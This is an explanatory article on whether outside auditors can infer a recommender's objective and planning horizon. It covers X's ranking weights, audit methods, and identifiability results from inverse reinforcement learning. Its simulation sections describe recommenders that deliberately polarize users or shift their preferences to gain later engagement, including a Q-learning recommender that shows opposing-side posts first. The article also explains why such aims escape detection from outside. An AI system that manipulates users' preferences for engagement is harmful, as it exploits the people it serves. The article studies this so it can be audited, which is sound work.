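# Detecting long-horizon optimization in deployed systems from the outside

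## What an outside auditor is looking for, and the three ways of looking

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos or posts, to show each user from a large set. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, give the Facebook feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Companies tune these systems toward results they can measure, such as minutes watched. Some results they care about take longer to appear, such as whether a user is still there next month or has formed a habit. Long-horizon optimization means choosing what to show now for its expected effect on results much later. The same distinction applies to chatbots, whose developers can tune replies to earn a good rating today or to bring the user back next week.

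An outside auditor is a researcher or journalist who tries to find out what a system optimizes, and how far ahead, without relying on the company's word. Most have only black-box access, meaning they can supply inputs and see outputs but cannot see the code, the model or the logs. For a feed, the inputs are whatever an account does (searching, watching, scrolling past) and the outputs are the items shown and their order.

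### How a feed is made

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes four stages of recommendation. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then uses a lightweight computation to pick promising candidates from possibly billions of items. On YouTube, this step leaves hundreds or thousands of videos, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. Next, a model scores each candidate for this user at this moment, and the platform orders the candidates by score. Finally, the platform adjusts the order for secondary purposes, such as breaking up a run of near-identical clips.

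The scoring stage matters most to an auditor, and X (formerly Twitter) offers the clearest view of it, because the company has published much of its code. For each candidate post, a model estimates the probability that this particular viewer will like it, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on. The notes that X (2026) supplies with the code give the rule for combining these predictions:

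score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes and replies have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones. In August 2026 X published the weights too. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relays a count of about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In an invented example, one post has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a copied link, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17. A second post has chances of 5%, 2% and 1%, so it scores 0.025 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.325. The second post ranks higher although the viewer is only a quarter as likely to like it.

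The weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have already done. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that much commentary got this wrong. Rare actions need large weights to affect the order at all. X then adjusts the sum, for example by cutting the score of an author's second post to 62.5%. In the August code, a few thousand candidates go in, 50 survive the ranking and 35 reach the screen.

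Small changes in the weights can alter what people see. Facebook once gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, report that critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and that users received less problematic material after Facebook reversed it. Platforms also change the weights while auditors are at work. According to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by December 2026 X had raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" from 43.2 points in August to 55.72.

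Outsiders have not always been able to do this arithmetic. When the company first released code in 2023, an accompanying file gave weights under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default, with the real values stored elsewhere. They could tell which reactions the system predicted but not which ones it rewarded. They also caution that outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs, a limit that applies to any such release.

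### Objective, discount factor and planning horizon

The objective, or reward, is the quantity that developers train or tune a system to increase. This quantity differs between levels of a company. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) separates four levels. The top level is company-wide goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users. The second is team goals, which teams check over six to twelve months by comparing users who received new features with a group who did not. The third is the experiments of one or two weeks that teams use to decide whether to launch a feature. The bottom level is the ranking function, with its predicted clicks and replies. Only the ranking function operates when somebody opens the app; people use the other levels to decide which ranking function to install.

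The remaining terms are easiest to see in a small example. A feed has one slot to fill and two videos to choose from. Video A holds the user for 10 minutes tonight and has no further consequence. Video B holds the user for 4 minutes tonight and brings the user back next week for another 12. The reward is minutes watched. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of the next period's reward relative to this period's. With a week as the period, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4 + 12γ, so the feed picks B whenever γ exceeds one half. Over many periods the sum continues in the same way:

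value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one period later, and so on. If γ is 0, everything after r₀ drops out. Such a system is myopic: it picks whatever scores best now and ignores effects on later choices.

The planning horizon is how far into the future a system takes consequences into account when it makes a choice, and it lengthens as γ approaches 1. With a weekly γ of 0.5, a minute of viewing ten weeks away counts about a thousandth as much as a minute tonight. With a weekly γ of 0.95, it counts about 0.6 times as much. A value of γ needs to be stated with its period, since 0.5 a week is the same as roughly 0.906 a day.

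Real platforms face choices like the one between A and B. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Three weeks later, watch time was down by 0.5%, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A company that judged the change by a three-week test would have cancelled it.

A ranker can also pick video B without any planning in the software. Suppose people who watch B often press "follow", and engineers have noticed that people who follow accounts tend to come back. They add points for a predicted follow. The follow is now a proxy, a quantity measurable today that stands in for a later outcome, and a ranker with γ = 0 will pick B because B scores best tonight. The engineers looked ahead when they chose the weight. This is close to ordinary practice. Cunningham and colleagues drew on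 a workshop of 18 people, in which most of the platforms represented were large. Participants thought that deliberate acts, such as bookmarking an item or following its producer, were among the better guides to long-term retention. Platforms often want the weights that would maximize retention, but there is no agreed method for estimating them. Rules for variety can have a similar purpose because, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes, a repetitive feed may hold people better tonight but wear them out over time.

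So the company can be optimizing for the long run even when the ranker is not. An outside auditor sees video B under both arrangements, which is one example of a more general limit on what observed choices can reveal about γ.

### Why the horizon matters, and why an effect is not an aim

The example left open why the user comes back after video B. B may be the first part of a good series, or it may have shifted the user's taste toward videos that the platform can supply cheaply and endlessly. The sum 4 + 12γ is the same in both cases.

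Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) base their case for concern on this indifference in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their model, a user has preferences uₜ at time t, and the engagement from an item xₜ is the product uₜ·xₜ, which is large when the item fits the preferences. The item shown at time t also influences the user's preferences at time t+1. A myopic ranker compares items by uₜ alone, so it gains nothing by altering uₜ₊₁. Once γ is above zero, later engagement counts too, and the ranker can raise it either by finding items that suit the user better or by shifting the user's preferences towards ones that yield more engagement. Some preferences yield more because more content exists for them or because they are stronger. Training for long-run engagement therefore creates an incentive to shift preferences, even if no engineer has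 thought of doing so.

It is unclear how many deployed systems have that incentive. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023), from Google Research, described most practical recommenders of any importance as myopic and argued that they should optimize over longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues saw a growing trend toward optimizing long-term engagement with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward over sequences of choices. *PrefRec* (2022), a research example, learns a reward function from comparisons between users' past behaviour, then trains a recommender on it to increase long-term engagement.

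A change in a feed's users over months does not show that the system was optimizing for that change. Any recommender influences the people who use it. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a myopic recommender also drove users' preferences toward one spot, though less strongly than one trained by reinforcement learning. A ranker that shows a person their current favourite every night can narrow their tastes even if its scores take no account of future nights.

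In an experiment on real users, Facebook randomly assigned a group to a ranking function with fewer quality terms, the scores that push down clickbait and similar material. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active on most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Lower activity was against the company's interest, so it is hard to interpret this lasting effect as the ranking's purpose.

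Here, a system has a long-run aim if a later result factors into its choices, either through the reward it computes or through weights that engineers chose to bring about that result. The software itself doesn't need to intend anything. An aim can exist without having any effect, because tuning for return visits may fail, so a study that finds no change in users hasn't shown that nobody was trying to change them.

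Auditors run into this gap in practice. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) modelled which posts stayed near the top of Reddit's r/popular feed. Comments and recent votes raised the odds most, and there were hints of an interaction between undesired comments and a post's rank. The researchers did not conclude that Reddit had designed the ranking to promote antisocial content to increase engagement, but they could not rule it out.

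### Sock puppets, data donations and panel studies

Auditors rarely get to read a system's source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a systematic review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study, of news apps, had inspected source code directly. Nearly all other auditors work from inputs and outputs. Bekavac and Mayer observe that such methods can show how a system behaves but not why.

A sock puppet is an account that researchers run, usually with a program, to imitate a user. They control everything it does, including the age it declares, which videos it watches and for how long, and when it logs in again. They record every item the feed returns, so they can change one habit between two otherwise identical accounts and compare the results. The Wall Street Journal ran hundreds of these bots on TikTok in 2021, programming them to spend longer on chosen subjects such as thinness or sadness.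 AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) describes the method's weaknesses. Bots are far easier to run in a browser than in the mobile app that most people use, and the feed may differ between the two. No run repeats exactly, because recommendations depend on past activity and on how other users react. The most serious weakness for studying long-horizon optimization is that bots have no tastes to shift and form no habits, and they return the next week only if they are programmed to. Researchers can therefore use puppets to detect drift, meaning a gradual change in the mix of content an account receives, but not to detect an effect on people. They also cannot see the recommender's scores, the candidates it rejected or its objective.

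With data donations, users obtain their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. Most online services have let people download their personal data since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Researchers control little beyond whom they ask, but they see the histories of real people, which may include behaviour from long before the study began that the study cannot have altered. The main difficulty is that researchers cannot tell what a user would have done without the feed. If a user's history fills up with fitness videos over a year, the file does not show whether the feed encouraged that interest or the user would have developed it anyway. Clément Henin, a researcher whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed, favoured donated data on condition that the sample is representative, and thought browser plug-ins produced less representative samples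 because only enthusiasts for auditing install them. Platforms do not ordinarily hand over ranking scores, but X has made a partial exception. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* describes a tool that lets people who post regularly on X download a file on how the ranking system has treated their posts and account.

A panel study follows the same recruited people over time, by survey, by browser extension or by assigning them different feed settings. It is the only one of these methods that can directly measure a change in a person, since researchers can ask about opinions or mood at the start and again months later. In *Evaluating recommender systems*, a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023) class surveys and observation as largely descriptive and reserve causal conclusions for experiments, in which somebody deliberately changes part of the system.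 A panel that only answers questionnaires is therefore largely descriptive, as is a set of donated histories. If researchers randomly assign some participants to a chronological feed and leave the rest with the ranked one, they can attribute the difference between the groups to the ranking. They still cannot see what the ranking was built to maximize, and a myopic ranker could have produced the same difference. They may also find no difference. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that ranking changes can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect.

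## Why observed choices do not reveal how far ahead a system plans

Sock puppets, donated histories and panels all record what a feed showed and to whom. Even with perfect records, giving the exact probability of every choice in every situation the system can face, an auditor could not determine the discount factor γ without adding assumptions that the records cannot supply, because the same probabilities fit many values of γ. This is a problem of identification, which concerns whether perfect data of a given kind would fix the value of an unknown quantity. Running more accounts for longer does not solve it, because that only improves the estimates of the probabilities.

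### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed choices, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the choices that maximize a known reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out exactly which rewards fit a given pattern of behaviour.

Their model has states, written s, and actions, written a. For a feed, a state is everything the system has on record about a user at one moment, and an action is an item it could show. After each action the user moves to a new state s′ with some probability. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the system chooses a in state s, and the reward f(s,a) is what it earns at once by doing so. The value v(s) is roughly the total discounted reward the system can expect from state s onward. The total worth of an action is therefore

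Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[v(s′)]

where E stands for the average over the possible next states. The system favours actions with a higher Q but chooses with some randomness, which a number λ controls. When λ is close to 0 it nearly always takes the best action, and as λ grows its choices become more even.

Cao and colleagues proved the following. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and any function v whatever. Then the reward

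f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

produces exactly that policy, with v as its value function.

Substituting this reward into the formula for Q cancels the two future terms and leaves λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The term v(s) is the same for every action in the state, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. The other term gives each action exactly the probability π(a|s). The reward formula subtracts whatever future value someone assumes, so the choices stay the same.

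Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 1,000 states and 50 possible posts, there are 50,000 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 49 independent numbers per state, because the 50 probabilities must add up to 1, which makes 49,000 in all. The missing 1,000 numbers are the values v(s), one for each state. This shortfall remains even if γ is known.

If γ is 0, the future term disappears, and the reward for each item becomes the logarithm of how often the system picks it, plus a constant that depends only on the state. Any behaviour in which every option has a nonzero probability can therefore be explained by some myopic reward. An auditor who has only the choices can never refute the claim that a feed does not plan, or the claim that its γ is 0.99.

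A ranker that strictly sorts posts by score gives most options zero probability, so this theorem does not cover it, and the ambiguity is worse. As Cao and colleagues point out, one can assign a positive reward to the observed choice and zero to everything else. If the positive reward is the same in every state, it fits at every γ, because always making the observed choice earns the maximum reward in every period. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) describes the full set of rewards that fit such deterministic behaviour, and that set contains solutions for any γ between 0 and 1.

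Standard software has the same problem. Cao and colleagues show that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume the observed agent is myopic. An auditor who ran one of these methods on a feed could therefore recover a myopic reward only because the method assumed one.

### Comparing two users

Suppose a feed has one slot and chooses between post A and post B for a user called Maya. It picks B 73% of the time, so the log-odds of B are ln(0.73/0.27) = 1.0. If λ is 1, the log-odds equal the total worth of B minus the total worth of A.

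A myopic system would show B rather than A in Maya's feed if B's immediate reward were 1.0 higher. A system with discount factor γ = 0.9 would also show B if its reward were 0.8 lower tonight but 2.0 higher one step later, because −0.8 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.0. Maya's feed would look the same in both cases.

Economists met this problem when they studied how people and firms choose over time. For any discount factor from 0 up to 1, a researcher can find payoffs that reproduce the observed choices exactly. Abbring and Daljord (2019) trace this result to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In these models, choices look random from outside because the chooser knows things the researcher does not, even if the chooser does not randomize. This reasonably describes a feed that sorts by scores an auditor cannot see.

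Most economists have dealt with the difficulty by assuming a value for the discount factor, γ. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) reports that they usually choose one between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate the discount factor often find lower values. An auditor cannot assume a value for a feed, because the dispute is over whether its γ is 0 or 0.9.

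The better remedy is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable affects future payoffs but not the present one. Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare Part D, the American insurance scheme for prescription drugs. Patients in one study paid 25% of their yearly drug costs between $275 and $2,510, and all of the costs from there up to $5,726. A myopic patient would cut back only after crossing $2,510, while a patient who looked ahead would start cutting back as they approached it. If a prescription has the same benefit and price today for a patient at $1,500 and a patient at $2,400, any difference in how readily they fill it must come from what they expect later.

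The same reasoning applies to a feed if the auditor can find a second user, Leo, for whom the immediate gap between B and A is also −0.8. Leo opens the app every day whatever it shows him, so B gains the platform less in future visits, and the future gap is only 0.5. A planner with γ = 0.9 would treat the two users differently:

| User | Immediate gap (B minus A) | Future gap (B minus A) | Log-odds of B | How often the feed picks B |
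|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | −0.8 | 2.0 | −0.8 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Leo | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.35 | 41% |

The auditor sees only the last column and calculates that the log-odds differ by 1.35. The immediate gap is the same for both users, so it cancels in the subtraction and the auditor does not need to know its size. The future gaps differ by 1.5, so γ = 1.35 / 1.5 = 0.9. A myopic system would have shown B to both users equally often.

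This calculation requires the difference in future gaps, which the auditor has to get from somewhere else. If the auditor wrongly takes it to be 2.7, the estimate of γ falls to 0.5. With a weekly γ, a system that gives substantial weight to next month would then appear to nearly ignore it, and the auditor could not detect the mistake from the result. An error in the other direction might be easier to catch. For example, taking the difference to be 1.0 gives γ = 1.35, which is outside the permitted range.

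The restriction may also be false. Suppose the feed is myopic and Maya likes post B more than Leo does, so that the immediate gap is 1.0 for her and −0.35 for him. The feed would show B at the same rates of 73% and 41%. An auditor who assumed equal immediate gaps and a difference of 1.5 in the future gaps would report γ = 0.9 for a system that does not look ahead. Abbring and Daljord note that a false restriction can sometimes be detected because no discount factor fits the data. When one does fit, the data cannot show whether the restriction is true, and researchers must defend it on other grounds.

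Real pairs of users like Maya and Leo are hard to find. An auditor can approximate matched users with duplicate automated accounts, but if the accounts have identical histories, the system has no basis for predicting different futures for them. The auditor needs the users to differ in a way that affects only the future, and most things that predict whether people will come back also predict what they enjoy tonight.

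### A myopic score with a proxy makes the same choices

Suppose the auditor somehow gets all of this right and correctly arrives at 0.9. The software could still be a myopic ranker with a proxy, like the one that gave points for predicted follows. Here the engineers add a prediction of return visits to the score:

score = immediate payoff + 0.9 × predicted value of later visits

For Maya, B scores 1.0 higher than A (−0.8 + 1.8 = 1.0). For Leo, B scores 0.35 lower than A. The ranker, which picks whatever scores best tonight, shows B to Maya 73% of the time and to Leo 41% of the time, exactly the same rates as the planner.

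A myopic system can reproduce the choices of any planner in every state by using the planner's Q(s,a) as its score, because Q combines the immediate reward with the discounted future reward. Cao and colleagues relate their theorem to a 1999 result on reward shaping by Ng and colleagues, which shows that adding γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to the reward, for any function Υ of the state, leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. If Υ is the planner's own value function, the new reward already accounts for future rewards, so a system that considers only the immediate reward will choose as well as one that plans.

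A successful comparison of Maya and Leo therefore measures how strongly the feed's choices respond to later consequences. It does not show whether the ranker or its engineers looked ahead, or even whether anyone did. For example, the engineers might reward predicted follows because follows help new creators find an audience. If follows also happened to predict return visits, the feed would favour B for Maya even though nobody had been trying to bring her back. Someone who sees only the feed's choices cannot tell whether the engineers deliberately used follows as a proxy for return visits.

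A planner and a proxy can choose differently when circumstances change. Cao and colleagues draw on the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a rule that describes behaviour well under one set of conditions may fail under another, because people adapt. Suppose a rival app launches, and people who follow an account no longer come back more often than others. A planner with up-to-date estimates of return visits would stop favouring B. A ranker with a fixed bonus for predicted follows would keep favouring B until somebody changed the bonus. Even this difference disappears if the proxy is a direct prediction of return visits that the company retrains every night.

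Regulators would care about the difference for a similar reason. If they banned the use of return visits as a training reward, a planner built on that reward would have to change, but a myopic ranker with a bonus for follows might already comply.

### Why a valid comparison can give several answers

The example of Maya and Leo treated the future gaps of 2.0 and 0.5 as fixed numbers. In a full model, the gaps also depend on γ, because the value of a future is itself a discounted sum of the rewards in it. Changing γ therefore changes both the gaps and the weight they receive.

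Abbring and Daljord proved that an exclusion restriction does not generally single out one discount factor, γ. Under mild conditions, it narrows the possible values to a set of separate points, which is finite if the researcher rules out values very close to 1. In one of their examples, the log-odds of a choice differ by 0.04 between two states with equal present payoffs. The model's predicted difference is zero at γ = 0, rises past 0.04 at γ = 0.34, peaks, and falls back to 0.04 at γ = 0.95. The same difference therefore fits both a chooser with γ = 0.34 who has a lot at stake in the future and a chooser with γ = 0.95 who has less at stake.

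Finding no difference between the two states is not conclusive either. A myopic chooser would show no difference, but so could a planner, because the future differences can cancel out for some positive values of γ.

Some decisions are consistent with only one value of γ. In 1987 Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. A new engine resets the mileage to zero, so the future after a replacement is the same however worn the old engine was. The predicted difference is then linear in γ, so it can match the observed value at only one γ. Abbring and Daljord doubt that the exclusion restriction holds for buses. A feed has no equivalent of a new engine, because no post erases a user's history.

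Using several comparisons can help. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, γ = 0.17 and γ = 0.90 both fit one comparison, while 0.07 and 0.90 fit another, so only 0.90 fits both. They then changed the choice probabilities so slightly that the figures stayed the same to two decimal places. After that change, no single value fit both comparisons, and a method for estimating the range of plausible values returned two separate ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91. An auditor would need very large samples to measure a feed's choice probabilities more precisely than two decimal places.

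All these results also depend on an assumption about how the unseen influences on a choice are distributed. The conversion from 73% to log-odds of 1.0, for example, assumes one particular distribution. Abbring and Daljord report that if researchers assume almost nothing about this distribution, every discount factor from 0 to 1 becomes possible again.

Even using a single γ is an assumption. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider other ways of weighting the future. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t periods away has the weight 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, next week has a weight of one half, which an auditor could mistake for γ = 0.5. By the ninth week the true weight is one tenth, while γ = 0.5 would give about one five-hundredth. Under bounded planning, every period counts fully up to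 a cutoff and not at all after it. If a team counted visits over the next four weeks and ignored the rest, an auditor who looked only at next week's visits might conclude that the team cared about the distant future. Skalse and Abate proved that when an agent discounts in any of these other ways, its behaviour generally does not reveal enough about its reward to determine which policy would be best for it.

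### Other assumptions that narrow the range

Hao and colleagues use the shape of the payoff function in place of an exclusion restriction. Economic theory often implies that a payoff rises with some variable, rises ever more slowly, or doubles when all prices double. Each property rules out some discount factors, because the payoffs needed to explain the choices at those values would have the wrong shape. Properties stated as equations can narrow the discount factor to a few values or to one. Inequalities, such as the requirement that payoffs rise with profitability, usually leave a range.

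One study used crop choices from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much farmers in Story County, Iowa, discount future payoffs. If the payoff is assumed only to rise with market profitability, the yearly discount factor for a group that planted corn after corn about 40% of the time must lie between 0.681 and 0.848. This range excludes both myopia and the conventional value of 0.95.

A feed's payoff is harder to assign a necessary shape than a farm's. A farm's profit function follows from prices and costs, but engineers can give a ranking score any shape they like. An auditor can't even assume that the score always rises with expected watch time, because YouTube has deliberately lowered the scores of some videos that people watch.

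Another approach is to observe several decision-makers who want the same thing. Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents have the same reward but different, known discount factors, their choices usually determine the reward up to a constant. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied the case where the discount factors are unknown. In a small artificial problem with two planners, they found a reward that reproduced the behaviour exactly for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40% of those rewards led to large errors on new tasks. With three planners, a search in steps of 0.01 found a fitting reward only at the true discount factors, in this problem and in two others. Each additional planner adds more equations than unknowns, so a false explanation is less likely to fit the behaviour.

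Exact identification was possible in principle, but the estimates were not always accurate. One of the two algorithms that Yao and colleagues developed assigned the three planners discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but did not match the true values. The order might be enough for an auditor, for instance to say that one version of a feed plans further ahead than another. Platforms do run several versions at once in their experiments, but an outsider does not know which account has which version or whether the versions share a reward. Yao and colleagues left to future work the case in which both reward and horizon vary.

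An observer can also learn more by changing the environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a psychologist who rebuilds a maze to find out what a mouse wants. They separate harmless ambiguity, such as whether the reward is in dollars or cents, from ambiguity that arises because one environment does not test the agent enough. An experimenter can remove the second kind with a small number of environments if they can freely choose what each action leads to. But the method takes the discount factor as known, and auditors have little power to change a deployed system's environment. They can program a sock puppet to come back only after it has seen certain posts, but the feed's predictions come mostly from the behaviour of real users, so a few hundred unusual accounts would probably change them very little.

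### What a platform auditor lacks

One assumption of the theorems that no platform auditor meets is that the observer sees the same states as the system. A feed's state may include years of clicks, the time of day, the device and the pool of candidate posts. An auditor sees only part of this, so two moments that look alike to the auditor may be different states to the ranker. Suppose the auditor's figure of 73% for Maya is an average of two equally common situations, one in which the feed picks B 95% of the time and one in which it picks B 51% of the time. The log-odds in those situations are about 2.9 and 0.04, which average about 1.5. The auditor would calculate 1.0 from the 73% figure, and the estimate of γ would be wrong as a result.

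The auditor also doesn't know the future values, which are 2.0 and 0.5 in the example. These depend on how much each post changes the chance that a particular user returns, and on what a return is worth to the company. Even platforms struggle to estimate such effects, as YouTube's test with tabloid-style videos showed. A perfect measurement of the effect on users still might not match the values the feed uses, because those come from the company's forecast, which may be wrong.

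Finally, the theorems assume a policy that never changes. Cao and colleagues estimate choice probabilities by counting how often each action follows each state over a long period in which every state keeps recurring. On a real platform, a user's history grows with every session, so exactly the same state may never recur. The policy also changes, as it did when X revised its weights between August and December 2026. An auditor who recorded Maya's feed in August and Leo's in December could mistake that change for a response to the future. Running both accounts at the same time avoids this error but limits how much data the auditor can collect before the next change.

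Too little data can make an estimate of a system's planning horizon biased as well as imprecise. Xu and colleagues found that when they had few examples of an expert's behaviour, assuming a horizon shorter than the true one often reproduced that behaviour better. A longer horizon allows more possible policies, and with little data it is easy to choose a wrong one that happens to fit. An auditor who tries several horizons and keeps the one that best predicts a feed's next choices may therefore underestimate how far ahead the system plans.

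## Recommenders whose objective is known: simulations, Spotify and a leaked TikTok document

In a simulation, researchers choose the recommender's objective and discount factor themselves, so they can check an outsider's conclusions against the truth. Two real systems come fairly close to this, because Spotify has published the objective of one of its recommenders and an employee leaked an internal document describing TikTok's. In each case we can ask what someone who saw only the recommendations would have concluded.

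### Learners that were supposed to ignore the future

The obvious way to build a myopic system is to set its discount factor, γ, to 0. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether that is enough. They call an incentive hidden when it exists but the learner does not act on it. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks has an incentive to make its users more predictable, but a myopic one should never act on that incentive. They designed two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner with any means of discovering a future benefit will almost certainly pursue it.

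One is a prediction task in which the learner guesses two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero and the loss is the squared error, so guessing zero for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A myopic learner should never do this, because even a guess just above 0.5 raises the expected error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25, and the benefit, removing the error on the first number, comes only later.

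The other is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the previous round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1, so cooperating is better only if the discount factor γ is above one half. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0. Under ordinary training, the learners almost always defected, as intended, and they also passed the prediction test.

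The researchers then trained the same learners with population-based training, in which many copies of a learner train in parallel, each in its own environment. At regular intervals, the method compares the copies' latest scores, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had a γ of 0. Yet in large populations with short intervals, learners often cooperated, and in the prediction task they made the guess that lowered their immediate score.

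Much of this follows from the table. When the method compares scores, a learner that has been cooperating steadily earns 0 and a steady defector earns −0.5, so the method copies the cooperator. A learner that has just switched to defecting earns 0.5, but only once. The selection step therefore rewarded learners for the consequences of their earlier choices, although their own updates ignored those consequences and no learner calculated a future reward.

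To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with a different outer method, which adjusted learners to raise their total reward over the last few rounds. Cooperation appeared only when that total covered more than one round. They also found that cooperation can emerge without an outer method. A learner that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. It can come to rate cooperation as highly as defection because its estimates don't separate the effect of its current action from the effect of its previous one. In 10 of 30 runs, a simple learner with a γ of 0 ended up mostly cooperating this way, though only from a starting point that the researchers had chosen to make it possible.

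An outsider who knew the payoffs and watched one of these cooperators would calculate that γ was above one half, even though γ is 0 in the code. The value in the code describes how each learner updates itself, while the outsider's value describes what the whole training process favoured.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its ordinary level, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with populations of ten and selection after every step.

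Finally, they built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article, where a small neural network learned to predict clicks. They assumed that showing an article always increases the reader's interest in its topic, and that readers visit more if the top article interests them. Some drift was therefore certain, and they tested whether population-based training would add to it. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests moved faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

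Only recommenders with more than 60% accuracy caused the extra drift; weaker ones caused less drift than their ordinarily trained counterparts. The extra drift also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than any reader's interests, and context swapping did not reduce it. An outsider who watched only the site with population-based training would have seen interests narrow, but could not have told how much of the narrowing came from selection without comparing it with the ordinarily trained site.

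### Simulated users whose opinions can change

Other simulations start with a recommender that does plan. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender's changing a user's opinions because the changed opinions will bring it more engagement later. The formal definition compares a recommender trained in the real environment with one trained the same way in an environment where recommendations don't affect users' preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the first exploits user tampering. Nobody can apply this definition directly to a deployed feed, because real users' preferences can't be held fixed while a second recommender trains on them.

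In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender sends each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The "strong left" user has a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. The important assumption is that a post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They took this idea from research by Christopher Bail and others on political polarization among social media users, and they describe their version as greatly simplified.

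Under this assumption, the recommender can increase total clicks by giving some up now. Sending the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. With 15 left-wing posts still to come, the recommender more than makes up this loss if the right-wing post raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than two percentage points.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning, which uses trial and error to estimate the total future reward of each action. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the sequence, which revealed their leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter, although they clicked on few of these, and mainly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and mostly showed centrist posts to centrists, whom it could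 not polarize. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in its training.

An observer could not have detected the polarizing strategy from total clicks, because a crude rule that chose sources at random for the first ten posts, then stayed with whichever had done best, got about as many. Retraining still led to the polarizing strategy every time.

The order of the posts is more informative. This recommender counts only the posts it has sent from each source and the clicks they received, so a sock puppet with fixed habits would trigger much the same sequence as a user whose opinions can change. An auditor would see a run of posts that the account rarely clicked, followed by a return to the account's favourites. But on a real feed, a rule for political balance or an attempt to learn more about the user could produce a similar run.

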